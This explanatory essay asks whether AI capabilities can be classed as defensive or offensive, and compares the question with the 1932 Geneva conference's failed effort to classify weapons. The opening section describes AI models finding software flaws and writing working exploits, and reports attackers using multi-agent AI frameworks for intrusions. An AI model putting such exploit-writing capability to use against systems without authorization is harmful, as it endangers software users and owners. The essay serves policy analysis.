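# Can AI capabilities be sorted into defensive and offensive? Lessons from the interwar attempt to classify weapons

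## What would sorting AI capabilities into defensive and offensive mean?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in software, regardless of who uses it or why. Some people who work on AI policy want to speed up the development of capabilities that protect and slow or ban those that help an attacker. This works only if someone can tell the two apart. Diplomats once assumed they could do this with weapons. In 1932 a world conference in Geneva tried to identify which tanks, guns, ships and aircraft were offensive, but its experts could not agree. Computer security is the easiest place to see what sorting AI capabilities involves.

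In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at computer security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that could let someone break a program's security. The April release of Firefox included 271 fixes from that search, more than twenty times Mozilla's monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*.

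The same model can break into Firefox. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked it to write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to get in, for flaws in the browser that Mozilla had already fixed. It produced exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts see hacking groups and cybercriminals starting to use generative AI, including frameworks in which several AI agents work together on an intrusion.

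Whether finding flaws is a defensive or an offensive capability depends on why someone wants to know, what exactly they are sorting, and which test they apply.

### What the line is for

One purpose of sorting is to guide research and funding. A foundation that funds AI security work wants to know which projects will protect more than they endanger. It may be following a policy of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A rough ranking is enough for this purpose, since no hostile party has to agree with it. If the foundation misjudges a project, it has wasted a grant or, at worst, helped some attackers, and it can choose differently next year.

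The choice still has drawbacks either way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that both defenders and attackers use tools built on automated vulnerability discovery, so a broad restriction on it would slow the people repairing software. They also hold that the balance between attack and defense depends partly on who gets access to models and which research gets funded. A funder can act on those things without classifying a capability as offensive or defensive.

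The other purpose is to write a treaty, which requires much more. Rival governments have to accept the same line between defensive and offensive capabilities, and each has a reason to draw it so that its own best tools are permitted. Each must also be able to check that the others are complying, since a state that gives up a capability while its rival secretly keeps it may be worse off than with no treaty.

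Compliance with arms limits is easier to check for some objects than for others. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could count missiles, read serial numbers and watch the destruction. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, contrasts this with AI, where an inspector would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs because its operators can easily change the software. Close inspection can also expose trade secrets. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, gives the example of a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant full of valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The owner has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out.

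### Four things that someone might sort

Talk of "offensive AI" slides between four different objects, and a line that works for one of them may be useless for another.

A piece of **knowledge** is the hardest to sort. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its maintainers needed to know about the flaw to repair it, and an intruder would have needed to know the same thing to exploit it. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. Starting from the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anthropic controlled the timing of disclosure, withholding the details of more than 99 percent of its finds because no fix was out yet and planning to publish them later.

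Most policy proposals concern the **capabilities of a model**. Finding a vulnerability, fixing it and exploiting it are three separate capabilities, and for a while models were better at some than at others. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That gap had mostly closed by the next model, so a rule based on it would have been useful for about a month.

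A **finished system** is a model together with the tools, instructions and limits that someone has put around it. Carlini and colleagues made one by running Mythos Preview in a sealed environment with no internet connection, giving it the source code of one project, and telling it to find a vulnerability. The frameworks in Google's account are also finished systems, which their builders assembled for intrusion. A finished system offers more to examine than a bare model, because we can also look at what it connects to, what its instructions are, and what it does with a flaw it finds.

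The last level is a **use by a particular person**, such as a Mozilla engineer searching Firefox's code on a given day. Here attack and repair usually look different. But a rule about uses applies only once somebody has the capability, which is late for anyone hoping to stop it from spreading.

Hickey divides AI into similar stages to address a related problem, telling civilian AI from military AI. The stages are a model's inputs (data, algorithms and computing power), its capabilities, the systems people build on it, and the way they deploy those systems. He finds ambiguity at every stage, and rates the chance of telling civilian algorithms from military ones as "very low".

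### Four tests, four answers

Suppose we agree that the capability to classify is Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. We could classify it by its design, by who gains more from it, by its owner's intention, or by its user's authorization. The ability is neither offensive nor defensive under the first test, and looks defensive for now under the second. The answer varies by owner under the third test and by target under the fourth.

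**Technical design** means what the builders made a system to do. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. Carlini and colleagues describe the skill as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the gains which make the model better at patching also make it better at exploiting. No design feature therefore marks the model as defensive or offensive. The test works somewhat better on finished systems. In a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recounts that one of them found 77 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61 percent, across 54 million lines of code. That system is about as defensive as a design gets, but it still starts with the same search an intruder would make. Anthropic's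 own search setup, also meant for repair, goes beyond searching. When it finds a flaw, it delivers a bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which a maintainer wants as proof that the flaw is real.

**Relative advantage** is about whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while the defender has to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice it at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* leaves open which side will benefit more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain first if AI companies carelessly release models with these capabilities. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge amounts of random input until something crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, then became a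 standard tool for securing software. The forecast deserves some skepticism because it comes from the company that makes the model.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, under the name Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had this early access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional vulnerabilities. This is good news for defenders, but it comes from a period when a chosen set of them had the model early. The results could well be different when both sides have the same model.

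**The owner's intention** is what the party controlling the AI system means to do with it. The same capability would be defensive if Mozilla wanted it to make its browser safer, and offensive if a criminal gang wanted it to break into that browser. Intention is often the most important test when judging a person after the fact, but it is awkward for sorting capabilities in advance because intentions can change quickly and anyone can claim good ones.

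**The user's authorization** is whether the user has permission to do a particular thing to a particular target. People often confuse it with intention, but a user can have good intentions without authorization. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. Otto meant well and reported the flaw, but a rule that gave such tools only to vetted security professionals would have shut Otto out. When a bank hires testers to break into its network, they carry out an attack in every technical respect, but with the bank's consent. A government hacker may have full authorization from one state and none from the state that owns the network, which makes authorization a bad starting point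 for a treaty between the two.

Published definitions often mix these tests. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that offense or defense is not intrinsic to the technology, but they define offensive applications as AI systems "designed or utilized" to attack and defensive ones as those "designed or utilized" to protect. Because of the "or", Mythos Preview fits both definitions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes to define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause harm, including digital harm. This definition is meant to exclude systems that would first need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that could be adapted to find military targets. Mythos Preview needs no retraining, so Mozilla has a weapon under the "capability"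 half of the definition, even though only the intruder has weaponized it under the "employment" half.

### Dual use, and two questions about attack and defense

A capability like this is **dual use**, a term with two meanings that people sometimes confuse. One is used in export law, where EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software. The other is used in the life sciences, for research that promises large benefits but could also do grave harm. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares the two meanings and applies the second to AI. The meanings overlap but are not the same, since a soldier's gas mask is military but protective, while ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money, is harmful but needs no army. A broad definition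 that covers both is "useful for harm and also for protection or ordinary civilian work".

Even the broad definition is not settled for AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability exists, and borrows one from a 2023 US executive order. That order lists automated vulnerability discovery as a route to "powerful offensive cyber operations", a description that suits intruders' use of it but fits Mozilla's poorly. The label may also cover nearly everything. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is.

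Between states, dual use contributes to the **security dilemma**, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever its intentions, such a fleet could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade. Similarly, a government that acquires a flaw-finding model to secure its own networks could also use it to find flaws in its neighbors' networks.

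How bad the dilemma gets depends, for Jervis, on two things. The **offense-defense balance** is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. One can put it in money: does it take more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack? One can also ask whether, with the forces both sides already have, it pays to strike first or to wait. **Distinguishability** is whether an observer can tell means of attack from means of defense. (Hickey uses the word for telling military from civilian, which is a different matter: a fighter aircraft is plainly military, and it can both attack and defend.)

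The balance and distinguishability are easy to confuse, because "defensive" can mean "helps defenders more" or "recognizably meant for defense". If flaw-finding AI favored defenders everywhere, even if everyone had it, a funder could support it in good conscience. But an inspector who found such a model in a rival's data center couldn't tell whose software it would be used to search. If writing exploits instead required a special kind of model that inspectors could recognize, a treaty could ban that kind of model, even if attackers had the advantage.

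## How did the Geneva conference of 1932 try to identify offensive weapons?

The League of Nations, the international organization founded after the First World War, opened its Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments in Geneva in February 1932. Treaties signed in Washington and London had already limited the largest navies by size and number. Several delegations wanted qualitative disarmament, banning or limiting chosen types of weapon rather than cutting the number of all weapons. If the conference could remove the weapons an invader needs while leaving those a defender needs, every country would be safer.

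On April 11 the American spokesman, Hugh Gibson, moved to abolish "aggressive weapons" and listed tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas, according to the newspaper report *10,000-Ton Limit*. André Tardieu of France attacked the idea. According to *Prohibited Arms*, he asked whether a nation that had already broken the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, would hesitate to use forbidden weapons. He then looked at the German delegates, whose country was building a "pocket battleship", a small warship with very heavy guns, and wondered whether someone might one day invent a pocket gun.

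Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, looked for words that the French could accept. Lester (1932), Ireland's delegate, described the drafting in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*. The British told him they wanted a text that would mark progress and avoid the fate of the American proposal. Their draft asked the conference to approve only a principle, "without prejudice" to other proposals, and Lester thought this might be enough for the French. The principle that the experts then had to apply had won support partly because it named no weapon.

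### The three criteria

On April 22 the conference adopted two resolutions that Simon had proposed. Their text is in Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament. One approved the idea of choosing classes of weapons that a general treaty would ban for all states or put under international control. The other told expert commissions to select the land, sea and air weapons that were "most specifically offensive", "most efficacious against national defence" or "most threatening to civilians".

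Because of the "or", a weapon needed to meet only one criterion. Simon's earlier wording, printed in the Taranaki Daily News' *Disarmament Decision* (1932), had joined "offensive" and "threatening to civilians" with an "and". The word "most" was less helpful because it required a ranking, and the conference did not say how far down the ranking a ban should reach.

The Land and Naval Commissions met on April 26. The League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932) record that the naval delegates immediately disagreed about what the question meant. Some took "offensive" to mean useful for invasion, and wanted to look for weapons whose built-in characteristics would help the aggressor in a sudden attack more than the victim. Others replied that whether any warship is offensive or defensive depends on whether the aggressor or the victim is using it. Still others said that national defense covers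 far more than repelling an invasion, and that nobody had defined it.

The Naval Commission found that nearly all naval weapons are to some extent both offensive and defensive. It also found that sorting them on purely technical grounds was "very difficult, if not impossible", since a weapon's character varies with each country's circumstances. It instead asked delegations which weapons, by their specific character, would be most likely to bring rapid success to a state that adopted a policy of aggression or undertook offensive operations. They were to answer "without prejudice" to the weapons' defensive purposes.

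That is a different test from "specifically offensive", which sounds like a matter of technical design. The new question is closer to relative advantage, but it covers only the benefit to the attacker. A weapon that helped an attacker win quickly would count as offensive even if it helped a defender more.

The Land Commission simplified the question by treating the weapons most effective against national defense as the most specifically offensive. The Soviet delegation disliked the whole discussion and thought the technical characteristics of modern armaments allowed a definite numerical answer.

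### Guns and tanks

The Land Commission's experts reasoned that an invader has to break through fortifications, so they worked out which guns could destroy them. Concrete about two meters thick takes a gun of more than 320 mm caliber (the width of the bore) firing shells of more than 500 kg. Concrete about one meter thick takes a gun of roughly 250 mm firing shells of roughly 200 kg. A 155 mm shell penetrates only 45 cm. On May 23 the commission unanimously agreed that mobile guns able to destroy such fortifications were the artillery most threatening to national defense.

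The delegations did not agree on guns between about 100 and 250 mm, a range that included the caliber armies used most, about 150 mm. These guns can wreck trenches and field works, which a defender also has to do when an invader has dug in. One group of delegations put the line for offensive guns at about 100 mm, another at 155 and another at 220, while others thought guns in this range were more necessary to national defense than threatening to it. Germany took "about 100 mm" to include every gun of 77 mm and over. Some delegations doubted that one limit would suit every country, because smaller guns can threaten a country with weaker defenses.

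General van Tuinen, the Dutch expert, addressed the problem of the counterattack by arguing that concrete shelters take four or five weeks to build and harden, so an invader who has just arrived will not have any. An army that needs to destroy concrete on the battlefield is therefore probably attacking people on their own soil, and 155 mm guns are enough against improvised works. This argument holds only for a short war, because an invader who keeps the ground for two months can build concrete shelters too.

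The civilian criterion depended on the depth of the battlefield, because a gun that fires beyond the troops and their supplies mostly endangers civilians. Austria, Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Soviet Union put the depth at 15 to 20 km. A larger group, including Britain, France and the United States, agreed on about 20 km for the troops actually fighting but counted motorized reserves and ammunition dumps up to 50 km back. Guns of just over 105 mm could reach 15 km beyond the front line, and those over 200 mm could reach 25 km. No standard gun of the day could reach 50 km, so the criterion would not have covered any of them if the battlefield was taken to be that deep.

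Tanks were even harder to classify, because the experts could not agree on what a tank was. They found that tanks, which usually ran on tracks, crossed broken ground and trenches better than armored cars did. But some armored cars could also drive off-road, and the experts found no precise technical distinction between the two.

The commission discussed this reply on May 31. Gibson called the reply "verbose, indeterminate and inconclusive" in a telegram to Washington that day, *Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*. Colonel Strong, the American among the experts, blamed politics. He reported that the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them, that France wanted no restriction on mechanized warfare, and that Britain feared for its lighter vehicles. Strong may well have been right, but the Americans also had a stake,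 since they had already proposed to abolish tanks.

At the same meeting, Britain proposed that all armed and armored vehicles over 25 tons count as specifically offensive. France answered that only tanks of about 70 tons qualified, because only those could be used against permanent fortifications. This surprised Gibson, who had understood the French to believe that medium tanks might be offensive while very heavy ones, which cannot travel far, were purely defensive.

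The British judged tanks by whether they could cross trenches, and the French by whether they could attack a modern fortress. By British figures, a tank needed to weigh about 35 tons to cross a gap of 2.4 to 3 meters. A 16-ton tank could cross 2.2 meters in good conditions, and a tank under 10 tons no more than 1.5. The French thought a tank would need to weigh at least 100 tons to withstand a fortress's weapons, or 70 with a generous allowance for technical progress. But France also argued that weight was no guide to offensiveness, because defenders would use very heavy tanks as mobile fortresses behind their own lines. That argument is hard to reconcile with a line at 70 tons.

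Many delegations rejected any weight limit and wanted all tanks classed as offensive. They feared surprise attack most, and even light tanks could usually cross trenches and break through ordinary barbed wire. The delegations that preferred a weight limit replied that armored cars, and even commercial trucks, could also be used in a surprise attack.

The trucks raised a problem we would now call dual use. The experts estimated that under favorable conditions a country could start producing improvised tanks in quantity within three weeks, and armored cars within a week or ten days. Poland wanted any measure against tanks to also prevent countries from converting tractors or using tractor factories to make tanks. Other delegations warned that a ban would favor countries with a strong metal industry, which could design farm vehicles with conversion in mind. Some thought these concerns were exaggerated,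 because a converted tractor would always be worse than a real tank.

The delegations disagreed even about fortresses. Germany argued that a fortress close to the frontier is offensive, since troops can gather in it and its guns can fire into the neighboring country. Belgium replied that fortresses cannot move, and that a country planning an invasion would spend its money on a field army. Italy said the answer depended on whether the neighboring country had comparable fortifications. The commission passed on the delegations' papers without giving an opinion.

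The commission adopted its report on June 7. The Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported that the commission had admitted it could not agree on whether any single land weapon was offensive. That is accurate for tanks but a little harsh overall, since the text on the heaviest guns was unanimous.

### Ships

The Naval Commission tried to write a common text on each type of ship, failed, and printed the delegations' separate statements instead. The Hawera Star's *Disarmament Overtures* (1932) called the result inconclusive.

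Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia said that capital ships, the largest armored warships, met none of the criteria. They argued that countries with long sea routes or coastlines depended on these ships for defense, and that the ships were poorly suited to operating alone against merchant ships. Italy also cited its sea routes and very long coast, but concluded that capital ships were specifically offensive, most effective against national defense and indirectly most threatening to civilians.

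Seventeen delegations took a position in between. They held that capital ships become more offensive as their tonnage and guns grow, and that those above a certain size met all the criteria, but they disagreed on the size. Germany named ships of over 10,000 tons with guns of over 11 inches, which just excluded its own pocket battleships. Spain and Romania wanted a gun limit of 8 inches. France gave no figure, but would allow whatever tonnage a ship needed for protection against modern methods of attack. In an exchange printed in Time magazine, the French delegate, Charles Dumont, called the pocket battleship "definitely offensive", and Baron von Rheinbaben of Germany asked about the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the World War.

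Britain, Australia and Argentina argued that an aircraft carrier is only a floating aerodrome and cannot attack anything by itself. Whether it was offensive, they said, depended on the aircraft aboard, which were the Air Commission's responsibility. This argument separates a platform from what it carries, much as one can separate an AI model from the system built around it. But it did not settle whether carriers were offensive, because the Air Commission never decided which aircraft were. The Commission decided only, by 16 votes to 2, that a carrier's mobility increased its aircraft's ability to attack.

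Fifteen delegations counted aircraft carriers as offensive under every criterion. They said that a carrier brings distant targets within range of bombers, and that even if it carried only fighters and scouts, most scouts could also drop bombs. Japan agreed, adding that shore-based aircraft defend a coast better and more cheaply. The United States disagreed. It valued carriers for spotting an approaching fleet and thought they held too few aircraft to attack a coast with its own air defenses.

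The United States considered submarines offensive. It argued that they were the best naval weapon for preparing an attack in secret and striking suddenly, and that the victim's own submarines were not an adequate defense. Britain did not consider them specifically offensive, but thought they were the most threatening to civilians because of their design. A submarine has no spare sailors to take a captured merchant ship into port and no room for the crew of a ship it sinks. It is also weak on the surface. So its commander often has to choose between letting a merchant ship go and breaking the rules of war. France and five other countries replied that wartime submarine crews had followed their governments' orders, which was a political matter, not a technical one. They considered the submarine mainly defensive, and the best protection a small or medium navy could have.

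Italy and China held that a country needed submarines to defend itself as long as other fleets had capital ships, but that submarines would become specifically offensive if capital ships disappeared. Several smaller naval powers wanted to class only large submarines as offensive, and Spain suggested a limit of 1,000 tons. Japan said that size made no difference and that its own conditions required a maximum of at least 2,000 tons.

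The naval delegates came closest to agreement on mines, which they judged by location. They found that mines outside a coastal zone, which had yet to be defined, put civilians in serious danger. Several called mines inside that zone definitely defensive. But Britain, the United States, Italy and Argentina would recommend a ban on mines in the open sea only if the conference also abolished submarines, because mines were a good defense against submarines.

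### Aircraft

In the Air Commission, Germany proposed a motion that all military aviation met the three criteria. It argued that a country without air defenses has to fear every military aircraft. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the German delegate also pointed out that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had abolished German military aviation because of its aggressive nature. The commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. Austria, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Turkey and the Soviet Union voted with Germany.

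The majority then had to say which aircraft qualified. Several important countries used exactly the same aeroplanes in bombing and scouting units, so it could not simply name bombers. It agreed that an aircraft is more dangerous the greater its useful load (everything it carries beyond its empty weight) and the better it can reach its target.

But the commission's own technical study shows that useful load does not separate attack from defense. An aircraft needed a useful load of at least 3 tons to raid an enemy air base, while a long-range scout needed 3 to 6.5 tons and an aircraft for communication with overseas territories needed 4 or 5. Small aircraft were no safer for civilians, because any aircraft that could carry more than its pilot and fly far enough could be effective against a city if it carried incendiary bombs or gas.

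The delegations also disagreed about how to measure an aircraft. Eighteen wanted to use empty weight alone, while twenty-one wanted to add engine power and wing area, because a stronger engine lets an aircraft of the same empty weight carry more. The eighteen objected that designers could easily change engine power and wing area.

The most useful proposal came from Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which had examined a large number of aeroplanes in service. They concluded that almost every aeroplane with an empty weight above 1,500 or 1,600 kg met all the criteria. No aeroplane met them if it weighed less than 600 kg and had no more than 200 horsepower and 25 square meters of wing. They found no simple rule for the gray area between those limits, where the upper weight limit was about two and a half times the lower one.

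France also proposed two limits for aircraft, with figures to be set later. National air forces would have to give up aircraft above the higher limit, and could keep those between the two only if they promised to place them at the League's disposal when it acted against an aggressor. Applying this rule would not have required deciding whether a given aircraft was mainly offensive.

Nineteen delegations, including those of Britain, France and the United States, wanted to add a sentence to the conclusions saying that the aircraft most effective against national defense may also, in certain circumstances, be the most effective for a country's own defense. Twenty-two voted to leave it out because they thought it unnecessary in a reply to the conference, though they did not deny that it was true. In October, De Madariaga (1932) wrote in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*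 that the commission had not agreed on which air weapons were offensive, although its members' detailed proposals might serve as a basis for discussion.

### Where seven delegations stood

The table shows which weapons seven of the delegations wanted to class as offensive or to abolish because they were offensive. It is based mainly on League of Nations documents. The gaps are in the columns for guns and tanks, because the Land Commission mostly listed opinions without saying whose they were.

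| | Mobile guns | Tanks | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Over 155 mm | Over 25 tons (May), over 20 (July) | None | Depends on the aircraft aboard | None, but most threatening to civilians | No line given |
| **United States** | Large guns, no figure | All | None | None | All | Bombers (June) |
| **France** | Not recorded | About 70 tons and over | Above the size needed for protection | None, if they carry no bombers | None | No clear line possible |
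| **Germany** | Over about 100 mm | All | Over 10,000 tons with guns over 11 inches | All | All | All |
| **Italy** | Not recorded | Not recorded | All | All | Only if capital ships disappear | All but some single-seaters and light trainers |
| **Soviet Union** | Over about 100 mm | All | Over 10,000 tons with guns over 12 inches | All | All, especially over 600 tons | All |
| **Japan** | Not recorded | Not recorded | None | All | None | No line given |

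### Gas, germs and fire

The conference assigned the question of chemical and bacteriological weapons to a special committee of fourteen states, which met seven times between May 18 and May 31. All seven countries in the table had seats on the committee, and it still agreed on resolutions, which are in the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932).

The committee started from the premise that chemicals become weapons only through how people use them, since people also make and use them for peaceful purposes. Much of the equipment also had peaceful uses. Some devices could spread chemicals in war or in peacetime work, and only a few served chemical warfare alone.

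The committee then applied the three criteria to chemical weapons. Everyone agreed that these weapons threaten civilians, because whoever releases a gas can't control it and it may drift to people far away. Most members also thought gas was specifically offensive and especially effective against national defense, but some thought it could serve attackers and defenders equally well. The committee saw no point in settling this disagreement, because the threat to civilians was enough under the April resolution.

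The committee wanted to prohibit the use of any harmful substance, whether solid, liquid or gas, to injure an adversary. It defined these substances by their effect on living creatures rather than by their chemistry, so that the definition would also cover substances nobody had discovered yet. It did not grade gases by how harmful they were, because such a scale would have needed constant updating and because it would have been hard in war to tell which gas the enemy had used. An army that fired a permitted gas might face an honest but false accusation of firing a forbidden one.

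One delegation pointed out that tear gas, taken alone, did not meet the civilian criterion, and that police could use it to avoid bloodshed. The committee accepted the point about police but kept tear gas in the prohibition for war. It excluded smoke screens that are harmless in normal use, and fumes from ordinary explosives unless the explosives were designed or used to produce them. The only equipment it condemned was equipment "specially constructed" for chemical warfare.

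Bacteriological weapons met the criteria because epidemics attack everyone and nobody has a sure way to stop them. The committee would have included them anyway, because its members found them more revolting to the conscience of humanity than any other method of war. Their definition covered every way of spreading disease to people, animals or plants in order to injure an adversary. The later treaty banning biological weapons took this approach of defining weapons by their purpose further.

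The committee managed to separate defensive incendiary weapons from offensive ones by considering their design and target together. It found that projectiles designed to start fires were particularly threatening to civilians, because fires spread beyond the point of impact. But these projectiles were also very effective against aircraft, and banning that use would have given aircraft a considerable advantage. The committee therefore exempted projectiles designed specifically for anti-aircraft defense, on condition that armies used them for nothing else. It added that the exemption could lapse if the conference stopped the military use of aircraft.

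The committee had an easier task than the other three in one respect, because it dealt mainly with the use of these weapons in war and deliberately left aside how to put the prohibition into practice. The Soviet delegation objected that this did little more than repeat the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an agreement against chemical warfare that several states had not ratified. It wanted to prohibit peacetime preparations for chemical war, including as many lethal substances and devices as possible. That would have brought back the problem of peaceful uses, and the other delegations declined to discuss it.

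### Hoover's proposal and the July resolution

After the reports came in, Germany submitted a complete list of offensive weapons on June 14. The list included artillery of more than about 100 mm, all tanks, capital ships of more than 10,000 tons, aircraft carriers, submarines, all military aircraft, and fortifications less than 15 km from a frontier. It closely matched what the Treaty of Versailles already denied to Germany.

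On June 22 Gibson read out a plan from President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to "cut through the brush" and reduce the world's arms by nearly a third. Hoover aimed to increase the comparative power of defense by reducing the power of attack. He proposed abolishing all tanks, all large mobile guns, chemical warfare and bombing planes, while leaving countries free to build as many fixed fortifications as they liked. Armies would shrink by a third, not counting the troops each country needed to keep order at home. The United States would give up more than a thousand heavy mobile guns, about 900 tanks and about 300 bombers.

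Hoover's naval proposals did not follow the American delegation's classification. The delegation had called submarines offensive, yet he proposed only to cut their tonnage by a third and cap each country at 35,000 tons. He proposed the same one-third cut for battleships, which the delegation had said were not offensive.

Britain replied on July 7. According to Hansard, the government was "entirely at one" with Hoover on prohibiting specifically offensive weapons, but it set its own limits, proposing to ban mobile guns over 155 mm and tanks over 20 tons. It said lighter tanks were unsuitable for attacking strong defenses because they had thin armor and crossed trenches poorly. It also said its small volunteer army needed them to make up for its lack of numbers. The second reason has nothing to do with whether a light tank is offensive. Britain went further than Hoover on submarines, asking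 for complete abolition or, failing that, a limit of 250 tons each.

The conference closed its first phase on July 23 with a resolution declaring that "a primary objective shall be to reduce the means of attack". Germany voted against it, after raising the question of equal rights for the countries disarmed after the war. The resolution prohibited air attacks on civilians outright. It would also abolish all other bombing from the air, but only once governments had agreed on measures to make the rule effective, including limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft and controls on civil ones. The conference adopted the special committee's terms on chemical, bacteriological and incendiary warfare, and asked the powers to confer among themselves on naval weapons.

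The conference called for a maximum caliber for mobile land guns and a maximum weight for tanks, but left both figures to be set in the future treaty. The caliber limit for mobile land guns could differ from the limits for coastal and fortress guns.

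## Why did the Geneva classification fail?

The conference never agreed on the two figures it had left open in July 1932, the caliber of mobile guns and the weight of tanks. There are three rival explanations for the failure. The idea of classifying weapons as offensive or defensive may have been unsound, because what a weapon is good for depends on the terrain, how an army plans to fight and what else it has. Governments may have labeled whatever weapons their rivals had as offensive. Or the real dispute may have been over French security and German equality, in which case no definition could have saved the conference.

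### The case for banning "tin-openers"

In a 1932 newspaper article, *World Peace*, the British military writer Captain Basil Liddell Hart used the history of the Franco-German frontier to argue for a ban. After Germany's victory in 1870, its chief strategist, the elder Moltke, planned to attack through Lorraine in any new war. He abandoned that plan in 1879 because France had built a barrier of fortresses. In 1897 his successor Schlieffen decided to go around it through neutral Belgium, which was less well defended. German heavy artillery broke the Belgian fortresses at Liège and Namur in 1914. The machine gun then helped stop the armies, which dug trenches that field guns could hardly damage. Liddell Hart argued that for the rest of the war, only masses of heavy artillery, and later tanks, made attacks possible.

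Liddell Hart called heavy guns and heavy tanks "tin-openers". He wanted to abolish the heavy gun and, as a secondary step, the heavy tank, and to limit all artillery to a caliber of 4 inches (about 100 mm). Defenders do not need to break through concrete and wire, so a universal ban would leave each country able to resist but much less able to invade. Germany could agree easily because it had already given up both weapons under the Treaty of Versailles. France would gain because its new frontier fortifications would be much harder to breach. Liddell Hart would not ban all tanks, since he thought it impossible to tell a light tank from an armored car. The conference's experts reached much the same conclusion a few weeks later.

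Liddell Hart thought that defenders had the advantage in 1932. Armies had more machine guns and fewer heavy guns than in 1918, and he was willing to bet against any offensive that met a well-equipped defender. He still wanted to get rid of offensive weapons, because he worried that generals could promise success to a government that wanted war. President Franklin Roosevelt, Hoover's successor, agreed with him about which weapons were offensive and also wanted to get rid of them, but because he thought attackers had the advantage. In his *Message to the Nations of the World appealing for Peace by Disarmament* (1933), he held that modern offensive weapons were vastly stronger than defensive ones, and that fortifications could no longer withstand aircraft, heavy mobile guns and tanks.

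Viscount Cecil, a prominent British supporter of the League whom Liddell Hart advised, made the political case for a ban in a speech in late 1932, printed in Hansard's *Disarmament and Sino-Japanese Dispute*. He conceded that once war broke out, countries would probably use any weapon they could find, whatever they had promised. But he argued that a ban was still worth having because it would change what armies had ready in peacetime, making a sudden knock-out blow less likely. He thought the fear of such a blow was the great cause of unrest between nations. He therefore would not have justified a ban on bombers by the suffering they caused, since all wars cause suffering.

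### Was the idea unsound?

In the House of Lords in May 1933, Cecil quoted the British army's manual on tank training, according to which the "true rôle" of tanks "is offensive action" (Hansard, 1933). Lord Hailsham, the war secretary, replied that the real offensive weapon was the machine gun, which mows down opposing troops. He argued that the tank was the answer to the machine gun because it protected the men inside.

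But Liddell Hart had credited the machine gun with rescuing the defense in 1914. Both men were right, because a machine gun can be used to hold a trench or support an advance. Here the idea of sorting weapons into defensive and offensive does look unsound, because an inspector could not tell from the gun itself which use its owner had in mind.

Cecil replied that attack and defense can be told apart at the start of a war, when the side that moves is the attacker, though he granted that they are hard to separate later because defenders counterattack. He believed the attacker could not move against properly organized positions without tanks, big guns and aircraft. The manual supported him at least on tanks, which it called the most certain way of breaking through wire.

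Looking only at the opening of a war removes much of the difficulty about counterattacks. It also helps explain why the experts agreed most easily on the heaviest mobile guns, since at that stage it is mainly the invader who needs to break permanent fortifications. But the argument assumes that the victim has organized positions with troops in them. Schlieffen, for example, planned around this by looking for the stretch of frontier where the fortifications were poor. A country with few fortifications, or whose troops have not yet reached the trenches, gains much less from a ban on tools for breaking trenches.

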